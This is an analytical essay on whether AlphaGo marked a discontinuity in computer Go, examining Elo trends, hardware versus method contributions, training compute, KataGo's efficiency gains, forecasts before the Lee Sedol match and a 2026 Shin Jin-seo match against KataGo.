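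The March 2016 result also fits the older record against human players better than the Elo figures suggest. A gain of one rank a year from 6 dan in March 2012 leads to 10 dan four years later. On computer-go.info's scale, a 9-dan professional ranks as a 9-dan amateur, and AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee suggests it was about one rank stronger. That is almost exactly where a line drawn in 2012 would have put it, and the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had drawn a similar line in 2011. The scale is rough, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing in the earlier record pointed to this level of play.

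### Chess, image recognition and older technologies

AI Impacts counts only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and it regards those as rare for measures that people care about. AlphaGo's jump is smaller than that on every baseline in the table except the stall. The group also excludes measures that start from zero, such as the number of scooters of a new model, because every new product produces a jump of that kind. Scott Alexander's summary of AlphaGo's rise counted even-game wins over professionals, which is close to such a measure.

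Computer chess is the natural comparison. Grace found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, quite smoothly until about 2008. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds one notable jump on the Swedish rating list, in 2008, equal to four years of progress. An earlier page from the group dates the jump to 2007 and estimates it at just over five years. The list's testers had moved some programs to faster computers at about the same time as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Grace concluded that the faster computers and the new program had both contributed, because two other lists showed large jumps without a hardware change.

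The chess jump was therefore about as large as AlphaGo's on the second baseline when measured in years of progress, but much smaller in points. Four or five years of chess progress is 200 to 250 points, while AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone was 961 or 1,211. Go programs had been improving several times faster than chess programs, so a much larger gain equaled about the same number of years of progress. At the chess rate, a gain of 1,211 points would take 24 years. Years are more useful for judging how far an advance departed from what people had reason to expect, and points for judging how completely the new program would beat the old one. Someone worried about one project suddenly dominating its rivals might reasonably care more about the points.

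A second AI case is AlexNet, the neural network whose victory in a 2012 image-recognition contest persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning. AI Impacts found that AlexNet's error rate was not more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend either, but the comparison used only two earlier years of contest results. An advance can evidently change a field's direction without being that far ahead of the trend.

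The choice of trend line also affects the size of jumps measured in other technologies. For the Royal Navy's largest class of warship between 1637 and 1876, AI Impacts (2015) counts eleven jumps of ten years or more in one measure of tonnage and six in displacement, if earlier growth was linear or exponential. If it was hyperbolic, accelerating more sharply than an exponential, there are none. Grace (2020) called much of the data in the wider investigation at least somewhat unreliable and said the methods involved many judgements, though she expected the broad outlines to hold. From 2009 onwards, the data for Go are better than for most of these technologies, but the estimated jump still ranges from less than one year to more than nineteen, depending on the trend line.

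AI Impacts did not set out to count smaller jumps, so its survey gives no base rate for jumps of two to seven years. But one occurred even in chess, a field known for regular progress, which suggests that they are not extraordinary.

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned Go, chess and shogi with the same method. Some people told AI Impacts that it was a discontinuity, at least in the ability of one system to play several games. AI Impacts had not checked this, but noted that people might not have cared enough about this ability to put much effort into it earlier, in which case a jump would mean little.

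That objection is weaker for AlphaGo, given the decades of earlier Go programming. But AI Impacts' caution about drawing conclusions from a single case applies fully. If the stall is taken as the baseline, AlphaGo represents a jump of 15 or 19 years, but it is still only one such case in AI, and the same method shows no such jump in chess or image recognition.

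## How much of the gain came from hardware and how much from method

In DeepMind's tournament, AlphaGo finished 961 Elo points above Crazy Stone when running on a single machine and 1,211 points above it when running on many machines. Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs. The single-machine AlphaGo had 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, and the version that beat Fan Hui had 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Brundage argued that such hardware differences make it hard to tell how much of the advance came from better methods, but DeepMind's experiments allow a rough estimate.

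### AlphaGo's strength at each hardware setting

In the 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues compared copies of AlphaGo that ran on different hardware, at two seconds a move.

| CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating | Gain per doubling of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2181 | – |
| 48 | 2 | 2738 | 557 |
| 48 | 4 | 2850 | 112 |
| 48 | 8 | 2890 | 40 |
| 428 | 64 | 2937 | 16 |
| 764 | 112 | 3079 | 176 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3140 | 94 |
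| 1,920 | 280 | 3168 | 42 |

Going from one GPU to two raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 points, while going from two to 280 raised it by only another 430. The one-GPU version probably did so badly because both neural networks had to share a single chip. From 8 GPUs to 280, a 35-fold increase, the rating rose by 278 points, or about 54 per doubling. The largest version won only 53% of its games against the version that had played Fan Hui.

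The gains are uneven partly because the copies also differed in their number of search threads, the lines of play that the program explores at the same time. The single-machine copies in the table used 40 threads and the 64-GPU copy used only 12, which may be why the 64-GPU copy was hardly stronger than a single machine. On one machine with eight GPUs, going from one thread to 40 raised the rating from 2203 to 2890. That gain came from software that kept the same chips busier, so it is hard to attribute to either hardware or new ideas.

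### Removing the networks and the random playouts

Silver and colleagues also removed the policy network, the value network and the playouts (quick games played to the end) in different combinations. Every version used 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs and had five seconds per move.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Full program | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without playouts | 2177 |
| Without the policy network | 2077 |
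| Value network only | 1655 |
| Policy network only, with no search | 1517 |
| Playouts only | 1457 |

The playouts-only version of AlphaGo is the closest to an ordinary Monte Carlo program. It had more CPUs than Crazy Stone but scored 472 points lower and won only 5% of their games. Its playouts used less hand-written Go knowledge than those of the best older programs. AlphaGo was therefore not simply an existing top program on a bigger computer.

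Adding both networks to the playouts-only version raised its rating by 1,433 points. The policy network raised the rating by 959 points when added first and by 813 when added after the value network, an average of 886. The value network's average, calculated the same way, was 547. Games between related programs tend to exaggerate rating gains, so these figures are probably somewhat too high, but they leave little doubt that the networks were essential.

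Playouts, the older method, also mattered. Removing them lowered AlphaGo's rating by 713 Elo points, more than removing the value network did. AlphaGo Zero later used no playouts, so how much they helped depended on how good the networks were.

The networks also needed fast hardware. The policy network took 3 milliseconds to choose a move, while the simple rule used in playouts took 2 microseconds. DeepMind tested a larger policy network that averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board. It won 69% of its games against the standard policy network without search but only 5% with search, because each evaluation took more than ten times as long and AlphaGo could examine far fewer positions. On faster chips, the larger network might have been an improvement.

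### How much of the gap extra hardware could have closed

Grace looked at how older Go programs improved with more computing power. In a 2008 experiment with two programs, MoGo and FatMan, each doubling of computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, so a program won about 65% of its games against a copy with half the computing power. The gains shrank as the programs got stronger. The gains also shrank for Pachi, another Go program, and they were smaller when the work was spread over separate computers that did not share fast memory.

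Any estimate of what AlphaGo's hardware could have done for Crazy Stone depends on how many CPUs a GPU is assumed to be worth. There is no correct answer, because GPUs are very fast at the uniform arithmetic in neural networks but less suited to playouts, in which every game takes a different course. The table uses three values and assumes that each doubling of hardware would have given Crazy Stone 50 to 100 points. The lower figure is close to what AlphaGo gained per doubling above eight GPUs, and the higher figure is Grace's.

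| One GPU counts as | Doublings to match the single machine | Share of the 961-point lead | Doublings to match the distributed version | Share of the 1,211-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 3–6% | 5.2 | 22–43% |
| 10 CPUs | 2.0 | 10–21% | 6.5 | 27–54% |
| 100 CPUs | 4.7 | 25–49% | 9.2 | 38–76% |

In the middle row, for example, the distributed version's hardware counts as 1,202 + 10 × 176 = 2,962 CPUs. That is about 93 times Crazy Stone's 32, or 6.5 doublings, which would be worth 327 to 653 points.

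The highest figures are unlikely. They require more than nine doublings at 100 points each, but Grace found that returns diminish and that separate machines are less efficient. They also depend on Crazy Stone being able to use the hardware. DeepMind gave every rival program the best single-machine configuration that program supported, which for Zen was only eight CPUs.

Hardware's share can also be estimated by running AlphaGo on less hardware. With one GPU, AlphaGo was still 252 points above Crazy Stone, so hardware would account for the other 959 points, or 79% of the distributed version's lead. With two GPUs, it was 809 points above, and hardware's share falls to 33%. The comparison is rough because these ratings come from games at two seconds a move, whereas Crazy Stone had five. AlphaGo was also designed for several GPUs, so the one-GPU result reflects that design more than what the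 method could do on a small computer.

The two approaches give different answers because hardware and method depended on each other. Neural networks gave the program a use for GPUs, which ran the networks fast enough to use in a search. A reasonable estimate is that hardware used during play accounted for a quarter to a half of the distributed version's lead, and for no more than about a fifth of the single-machine version's.

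Subtracting this hardware may not shrink AlphaGo's jump in years, because faster computers had also contributed to the earlier trend. Grace estimated that hardware accounted for about half of past progress in Go. If programs had been gaining 230 points a year, better methods alone were adding about 115. The roughly 600 to 900 points of AlphaGo's lead not due to hardware would then equal about five to eight years of progress in methods, compared with 5.3 years without any adjustment. If AlphaGo's one-GPU score is the fairer comparison, the figure drops to about two years. This estimate leaves out DeepMind's larger staff and the hardware it used in training.

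### Later versions on less hardware

DeepMind changed too many things at once in AlphaGo Lee for the gain to be divided cleanly between hardware and method. According to the 2017 paper by Silver and colleagues, DeepMind used larger networks and trained them for longer. It also trained the value network on games played by the whole program, not just the policy network, and used TPUs to evaluate positions faster.

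AlphaGo Master's gain of 1,119 Elo points over AlphaGo Lee cannot be explained by more hardware during play, because Master ran on four TPUs and Lee ran on 48.

Silver and colleagues tested one likely reason, the change in network design. They trained four networks on the same AlphaGo Zero self-play games and combined each with the same search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's plain network design with a residual one, which has shortcuts that carry information past some of its layers, added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. The merged network took less computation to run, but the researchers thought it helped mainly because learning both tasks together gave it a better general representation of the board.

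Together, these two changes added about as many points as AlphaGo's original lead over Crazy Stone. Residual networks came from research on image recognition, which is some evidence against Hanson's view that large gains are usually confined to one task, although someone still had to adapt them to Go.

The 2017 tournament also included AlphaGo Zero's network playing without search. It played the move it rated most likely in each position and reached 3055 points. That is only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan with its full search, which implies the network alone would win about 37% of games against it. AlphaGo's original policy network had scored only 1517 without search. Search added another 2130 points to the new network, bringing the full AlphaGo Zero to 5185.

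The bare network needed very little computation to choose a move because DeepMind had already done an enormous amount of computation to train it.

### The compute used in training

DeepMind spent three weeks training the original policy network to imitate human moves, one day improving it through self-play and one week training the value network, using 50 GPUs each time. That totals 1,450 GPU-days, or about four GPU-years, excluding the computation for any earlier experiments and for playing the 30 million games that supplied the value network's training positions.

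DeepMind used computing power to generate the self-play games, which gave it training data that it could not otherwise get. When it trained the value network on complete human games from KGS, the network memorised who had won. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on positions from the training games and 0.37 on new ones. When DeepMind used positions from the self-play games instead, the two errors were nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

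Training also reduced the computation needed during games. One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as playing a position out many times with the self-play policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation. Crazy Stone had no comparable way to use months of training to evaluate positions better, so comparing only the hardware used during games understates what DeepMind's resources contributed.

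AlphaGo Zero relied on training even more. In its three-day run it played 4.9 million games, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. At 150 moves a game, that is about 290 million seconds of play, so more than 1,100 machines must have been running at once. The 40-day run produced 29 million games with a network twice as deep, so it took roughly 12 times as much computation.

OpenAI's widely cited *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.4 months. AlexNet used about 0.0056 petaflop/s-days (one is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day), so AlphaGo Zero used about 1,700, or 1.5 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI aimed to be correct to within a factor of two or three.

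AlphaGo Zero was not far above that trend. OpenAI estimated that Google's 2016 neural translation system used 79 petaflop/s-days of compute, and growth of about tenfold a year would have brought that to roughly 800 a year later. AlphaGo Zero used about twice that, which is within the margin of error. However, the trend was based on unusually large projects.

A broader dataset makes AlphaGo look more exceptional. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues studied 123 notable machine-learning systems. For most systems since 2010, they found that the trend in training compute doubled about every six months. AlphaGo began a separate group of large-scale systems in late 2015, whose trend started two to three orders of magnitude higher and doubled about every ten months. The researchers attributed the gap to large companies with bigger budgets.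 They had first picked out the large systems by intuition, and they cautioned that other readings of the data were possible.

AlphaGo Zero was well above the trend even for large systems. That trend gives about 2.3 × 10²² operations for October 2017, and OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero is more than six times higher, which put it over two years ahead at the group's rate of growth. Sevilla and colleagues also cite an analysis that found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. But when they counted only record-setting systems, they found no change in the growth rate after September 2015. Whether DeepMind's use of compute broke a trend therefore depends on whether one compares it with typical projects or with the biggest ones.

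### KataGo and the falling cost of training

Later programs showed that much of this computation was unnecessary. KataGo, David Wu's open-source program, also learned from self-play starting with random moves. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu 2019) compares it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's method. ELF trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years, which is about one-fiftieth as much. DeepMind's main Go run for AlphaZero took about 41 TPU-years.

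Wu then repeated the early part of the training with one improvement missing each time and measured how much longer KataGo took to reach the same strength. The largest effect came from removing the network's predictions of the final score and of who would own each point on the board, which made training take 1.65 times as long. These predictions help the network learn where on the board a game went wrong, not just that it was lost. Training took 1.55 times as long when the network wasn't given certain Go-specific facts.

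The other improvements could also work outside Go. Giving each part of the network a summary of the whole board cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 1.60. Searching deeply on only some moves, so that more games could be finished, cut it by a factor of 1.37. Predicting the opponent's reply cut it by 1.30, and a better way of exploring unlikely moves cut it by 1.25.

The six factors multiply to about 9, not 50. Wu thought the tests understated the savings because they lasted only two days and several of the techniques became more useful later. Differences in engineering probably explain some of the rest. But no single measured improvement came close to accounting for the whole gain, as Hanson expects of most innovation.

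It is uncertain how far these savings carry over to other tasks. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) treats KataGo as its closest practical model but warns that the best way to divide computation between playing more games and searching more deeply may differ between Go and chess.

KataGo's developers used more computing power even after training became more efficient. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), later KataGo networks took more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, about 29 times as many as the version that passed ELF.

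Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, later developed Crazy Zero. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that Crazy Zero reached superhuman strength on limited hardware by learning from self-play and predicting territory. Coulom already knew that the approach worked, and chips had improved since 2015. Still, the new method gave him a far better result than Crazy Stone, with far fewer resources than DeepMind had. Large-scale hardware let DeepMind succeed before anyone had found methods that needed less computing power.

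### Smooth returns in Hex

If strength rises steadily with compute, a large increase in compute should produce a predictable gain. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) tested this by applying AlphaZero's method to Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex has simple rules and can be played on a board of any size, so Jones could train about 200 networks, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, in about 500 GPU-hours.

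On every board, the best strength available at each level of training compute followed the same curve. With too little compute, the programs played no better than random. Above a certain threshold, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling, until play was perfect. Each increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Results from small boards also predicted results on larger ones well.

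Jones found that a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time, and noted that a simple model gives the same result. In the model, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 100 numbers and the other 200, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the second player wins two times in three. In general, the odds of winning equal the ratio of the players' compute. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 400 Elo points, not far from the 500 that Jones measured. The match may be a coincidence, but the model shows how more compute could bring steady gains even in a game that seems to require deep insight.

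Jones had wondered whether strength would spike when a network discovered some key idea, but found no spikes in Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar steady gains in Connect Four and Pentago. All three are fairly simple games, but DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero also improved smoothly throughout its training in Go, passing AlphaGo Lee's level after 36 hours.

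Jones also measured how far training can replace computation during play. In 9×9 Hex, a program trained with ten times as much compute could use about 15 times less in play and be just as strong. At that rate, cutting play hardware twelvefold, as DeepMind did between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero, would take about eight times as much training. The rate in Go may be quite different, and AlphaGo Zero also had better networks, but the Hex result shows why a program that needs little hardware to play may still have taken a lot of compute to train.

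### How steady returns can produce a sudden jump

The public record in Go reflects the strength of the best program released, so it depends on both how much the biggest spender has spent and how strength responds to spending. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 100 points, with no jumps. If the leading programs double their compute every two years, they gain 50 points a year from compute. If better methods add another 50, the record rises by 100 points a year.

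A company that enters with the same methods and 64 times as much compute is six doublings ahead, so its first program beats the record by 600 points, or six years of progress. If it works in secret, the public sees one gain of 600 points instead of the six gains of 100 it would have seen had the company released a program after each doubling. People who knew the company's budget and how playing strength rises with compute could have predicted the result. But rivals usually don't know the budget, and in 2015 nobody outside DeepMind had the full method needed to measure how strength rose with compute.

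Such a jump is possible only if earlier spending was low. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the largest training runs used chips costing a few million dollars, and that the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. A hundredfold increase from $5 million is $500 million, which several companies could afford, but a hundredfold increase from $50 billion is $5 trillion, five times the world's annual spending on hardware. This supports Christiano's expectation that jumps caused by spending alone will become rarer as investment grows.

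A better method can have the same effect without extra money. In the example, a 50-fold gain in efficiency, like KataGo's, would add more than 560 points on the same budget. KataGo's gain combined many smaller ones, and if different teams had published them one at a time, the cost of training a strong program would have fallen gradually. Wu put them all into one program, so anyone comparing KataGo with ELF saw the cost fall 50-fold in a single step.

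## What forecasters expected before the matches

Hardly anyone outside DeepMind knew in 2015 how much the company was putting into Go. People who predicted when a computer would beat the best players had to rely on the public record or instinct, and they disagreed widely. In 2014, one leading programmer guessed it would take ten years, while another researcher thought it could happen soon.

### Predictions made before January 2016

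The ten-year guess came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone and named Monte Carlo tree search. In early 2014 Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap, and the journalist Alan Levinovitz asked Coulom when a machine would win without one. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. Levinovitz's article appeared in *Wired* on 12 May (American Go E-Journal, 2014).

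Coulom had reason to be cautious, because Zen had lost to Yoda with the same handicap and Go programs had made little progress over the previous year. Levinovitz suggested that programs might need another breakthrough as large as Monte Carlo search before they could challenge professionals. That was a good guess, but programmers began to consider the next breakthrough, deep neural networks for Go, later that year.

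The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar date by extrapolation. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that continued. At that rate, programs would gain ten ranks in ten years, but computer-go.info's scale put the best professionals only three or four ranks above the best programs, a gap that would have closed by about 2018. DeepMind's Elo scale implies a larger gap, which fits Bostrom's forecast better. His forecast depended as much on how far ahead he thought the champion was as on how fast programs were improving.

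In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, or about 2015, which was only a year too early. In his essay on AlphaGo, Brundage pointed out that Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the calculation in early 2015, after progress had slowed. The forecast was partly lucky because the slowdown and AlphaGo's jump roughly cancelled out.

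Other researchers were also more optimistic than Coulom. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who had long written game-playing programs, thought in July 2014 that a computer might soon beat Go's masters. Ten years earlier he had not expected it in his lifetime, according to IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* At a conference in early 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most. Alex Champandard, who followed AI in games, recalled that experts at a gathering around that time generally agreed that Google or another company could speed up progress with a concerted effort.

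In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, correctly predicted that a machine would reach world-champion strength at Go within ten years, but he was wrong about the method. He expected it to use the same kind of brute-force search as Deep Blue and thought Monte Carlo methods would not play a significant role, but AlphaGo used a Monte Carlo search. Wei's *Notch one more for computers* quotes a much worse forecast from the New York Times, which suggested in the summer of Deep Blue's 1997 victory that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go.

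The last forecast before DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui came from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. On 22 December 2015, Adrian (2015) asked there whether a computer would beat a professional Go player during 2016. Scott Alexander's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) gives the estimate as 30% before the announcement and 90% afterwards. AlphaGo had beaten Fan in private ten weeks before the question opened, but that match could not settle a question about 2016.

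By late 2015, Metaculus users were much more optimistic than Coulom had been, although their estimate of 30% meant they still thought a win in 2016 unlikely. If the chance were 30% every year, a win would be slightly more likely than not within two years. Someone who gave even odds of a win within ten years, and assumed the same chance each year, would put that chance at only about 7%.

The table measures errors from AlphaGo's victory over Lee in March 2016.

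| Made in | Forecaster | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | New York Times | Perhaps 100 years or more | At least 81 years too late |
| 2007 | Hsu | World-champion strength within 10 years | None |
| 2011 | Yamashita | Superhuman play in about 2015 | About 1 year too early |
| 2014 | Coulom | A win without a handicap in "maybe ten years" | About 8 years too late |
| 2014 | Bostrom | World champion beaten in about a decade, at one dan a year | About 8 years too late |
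| 2014 | Schaeffer | Plausibly soon | Too vague to score |
| 2015 | Bowling | Superhuman play within 5 years | None |
| December 2015 | Metaculus users | 30% chance of beating a professional in 2016 | It happened |

### Where "a decade early" came from

In the *Nature* paper that announced AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues (2016) wrote that people had believed a win over a professional was at least a decade away. They cited three works, including one by Schaeffer from 2000 and one by his Alberta colleague Martin Müller from 2002. A 2002 forecast of at least ten years was correct, since the win took 13. But these two works are too old to show what experts believed just before AlphaGo, and Schaeffer had changed his mind by 2014, as an article he wrote with Müller that year shows.

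Hassabis made a stronger claim in February 2016, when Northwestern University's Medill journalism school quoted him as saying that AlphaGo had come "a decade earlier than most experts in the field were predicting". Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on computer Go, so there was no good basis for saying what most experts predicted. He thought the claim arguably relied on cherry-picked opinions, and said that he and others had publicly called Coulom too pessimistic well before the Fan match was announced.

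Brundage's examples also have weaknesses. He published Bowling's answer and Champandard's recollection only after AlphaGo had beaten Fan, when people had more reason to remember the optimists. Schaeffer's comment was published beforehand, but "soon" is very vague.

Coulom and Bostrom both published dated predictions that were about eight years too late. Coulom's view deserves particular weight because he had written one of the two strongest Go programs. AlphaGo arrived years before some well-informed people expected it. But the claim that it came a decade before the field expected it rests on a few quotations, and the optimists' statements contradict that claim.

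### The odds against Lee

The Fan Hui result changed expectations quickly. From early February until the eve of the first game, forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, gave AlphaGo a fairly steady chance of beating Lee, which stood at 65% on 8 March. Metaculus had a similarly stable estimate, which stood at 64%. AlphaGo's victory over Lee therefore surprised these forecasters less than the Fan Hui result had in January.

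Go players were far more confident in Lee. In the Go forum poll *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, 80 of 113 voters chose Lee, 23 chose AlphaGo, and ten said it was too close to call. Only 12 people picked the actual score of 4–1 to AlphaGo, while 29 expected Lee to win all five games. Lee said in the announcement by Silver and Hassabis that he was confident he could win. Hyung Gu Lynn, writing after the second game, recalled that top professionals, including Lee, had expected an overwhelming human victory.

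Even Schaeffer, who had been optimistic in 2014, thought Lee would win. The Go programmer David Fotland also expected Lee to win, but he told Scientific American in *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* that Lee would "be shocked at how strong the program is".

Players could judge AlphaGo only by its October games, and it improved by about three stones before it met Lee. They may have assessed the October version quite accurately, but they underestimated how much a program could improve in five months, even though Facebook's darkforest had recently gained two or three ranks within a few months.

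Once Lee had lost two games, forecasters may have gone too far the other way. The 73 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* gave him a 25% chance. If the three games were independent and equally difficult, that corresponds to about 9% per game, because 0.91³ is about 0.75. Lee won the fourth game. Events with a 25% chance happen often enough that this was not a serious failure, but the forecast shows how far two games had moved opinion.

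### Yudkowsky's figure of 20%

In 2021 Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee, and that he had not disagreed at the time. He cited this as an example of superforecasters failing, and said he had bet with them and changed his views afterwards.

A commenter looked up the old forecasts, found the 65% and 64% figures, and called Yudkowsky's statement false. The commenter added that much of Yudkowsky's argument seemed to depend on AlphaGo having been surprising, so it would matter if he had misremembered how surprising it was.

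Yudkowsky replied that he would be surprised to have remembered this so badly, since he had bet his own money and advised others to bet too. He added that anyone could forecast on the two websites, whereas he was talking about superforecasters. As an example, he linked to a Good Judgment Open discussion in which a superforecaster gave AlphaGo a 10% chance and later 5%.

This superforecaster thought that Fan, who had won two informal games against AlphaGo, would be lucky to win one in ten against Lee. The superforecaster also cited the professional Myungwan Kim, who had found weaknesses in AlphaGo's timing and expected its strength to level off if it mostly played against itself. Chess programs had taken nine years to get from their first win over an International Master, a rank below grandmaster, to beating Kasparov, so going from beating Fan to beating Lee in five months seemed very ambitious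 to the superforecaster.

Another user objected that DeepMind had chosen the March date itself and put up a $1 million prize, which it would hardly have done if it expected to lose. This is a good argument, but how far it should move a forecast depends on the starting point. Suppose DeepMind was four times as likely to issue such a challenge if its program was going to win. A forecast of 5% would rise to about 17%. For the date and prize alone to raise it to 65%, DeepMind would have to be about 35 times as likely to do so. The superforecaster did not want to read too much into DeepMind's behaviour and stayed at 5%.

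A second superforecaster on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo an 8% chance, but said this was partly because they were "playing the game", meaning the website's scoring competition. They also noticed that most forecasts favored AlphaGo.

Yudkowsky was right that some superforecasters were very doubtful, and these two were more doubtful than he remembered. But two people are too few to establish a figure for superforecasters as a group, and the forecasting public as a whole favoured AlphaGo. The commenter accepted that Yudkowsky might have meant a subset. On Metaculus, a fairly large number of users chose 20%, but more than 80% of users gave AlphaGo a better chance than that.

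Another participant in the discussion defended the substance of Yudkowsky's argument, saying that forecasters had still made a large correction in January and that it hardly mattered whether Fan's defeat or Lee's had caused it. This reasonably defends the claim that AlphaGo surprised people, but it does not show that forecasters failed to predict the Lee match, because by then the combined forecasts favoured the right winner.

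### Surprise and discontinuity

Surprise is the difference between what happens and what a person expected, so it depends on what that person knew. But two people who use the same data and trend line will find the same discontinuity, however much each knew beforehand.

Steady progress can surprise people who have never plotted it. Suppose Go programs gain one rank a year and the best is three ranks below the champion, so the champion will lose in three years. A player who believes the gap is ten ranks will think the program won seven years early, even though it improved at the same rate throughout. In October 2026, Todd reported in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that nearly all forecasters had again underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. He attributed his own errors partly to doubting that a recent faster trend would last.

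A real jump can also be unsurprising. Someone who had learned in 2014 that DeepMind was about to put some 15 people and a large amount of hardware into Go might well have expected a win within two years. The public ratings would still have shown the same jump. Champandard's experts seem to have had roughly this possibility in mind, although they could not say whether or when a company would make the effort.

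Surprise is therefore good evidence of a discontinuity only when the people who were surprised had been following the trend. Coulom had followed it closely, but his forecast of ten years makes sense only if the slower pace after 2012 continued. Closing a gap of three ranks would take more than ten years at that pace, but only three at the earlier pace of a rank a year. Coulom's and Yamashita's forecasts differ in which pace they assume, and the same choice determines whether AlphaGo looks decades ahead of the trend or barely ahead.

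For people who want time to prepare for a new capability, surprise matters more than the trend, because a smooth curve gives no warning if nobody has plotted it. Coulom was about as well placed as anyone outside DeepMind to provide that warning, and his forecast was still off by about eight years.

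## How fast programs passed through the human range and how far beyond it they went

Yudkowsky and Brundage both thought the range of human skill was narrow. The usual argument is that people have similar brains and learn in similar ways, so the gap between an ordinary player and a champion is small compared with the range of possible skill. A program that improves steadily should therefore pass through the human range quickly and end up far above it.

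### Thirty years or five months

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that Go programs took more than 30 years to cross that range. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, and by 1987 programs were already better than human beginners. Grace dated superhuman play to May 2017, when AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie in a three-game match. Three games are too few to prove that Master was the stronger player, but AlphaGo Zero later won 89 of 100 games against Master. Under the Elo model, this result implies that AlphaGo Zero would win at least half its games against Ke if Master would win even 11% of its games against him.

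Grace's human range starts with people who have just learned the rules, so the thirty years programs took to cross it do not necessarily refute the narrow-band argument. The table splits the range into three stretches, using computer-go.info's scale, which puts Fan Hui at 6⅔ amateur dan and Lee Sedol at 9.

| Stretch | Ranks | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (30 kyu) to strong amateur (6 dan) | 35 | Before 1987 to March 2012 | More than 25 years |
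| Strong amateur to professional (Fan Hui) | ⅔ | March 2012 to October 2015 | 3.6 years |
| Professional to champion (Lee Sedol) | 2⅓ | October 2015 to March 2016 | 5 months |

Programs spent most of Grace's 30 years at ranks that professionals pass as children. At the long-run pace of about one rank a year, they would have needed a little over two years to get from Fan's level to Lee's. AlphaGo took five months, or 19 months if the endpoint is Ke's defeat instead of Lee's. The narrow-band argument therefore holds for professionals but not for human players in general.

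The middle row shows that programs can take years to cross even a narrow part of the human range. That part may have been wider than the row suggests, because Fan was more than four ranks above the best earlier programs in DeepMind's ratings.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

For years it was hard to tell how far above the human range the programs had gone, because the best players rarely played serious games against them. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, describes casual games on the Fox server, where professionals can challenge the program FineArt and receive two handicap stones. FineArt wins about 90% of these games, but each side has only a minute per move.

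In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul for a large cash prize. Shin won 2–1, but he had the advantage of two handicap stones in every game and much more time than KataGo.

| Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

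The outcome of the first game depended on an odd opening move by KataGo. According to Morse, Shin took it as a sign that the program was choosing moves to exploit a human. Shin played too defensively, then tried to make up for it by starting a fight in the centre, and lost. 이 (2026), in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, reported the game as another failure to beat the machine.

In the second game, Shin opened with the "flying knife", a long memorised sequence that fills a corner and leaves KataGo less room to catch up. Shin was in trouble in the middle of the game but held on to win. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) called this the first win by a professional over KataGo in an official game, though with a two-stone handicap. In the third game, Shin avoided fights and concentrated on territory. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credited this plan for the win.

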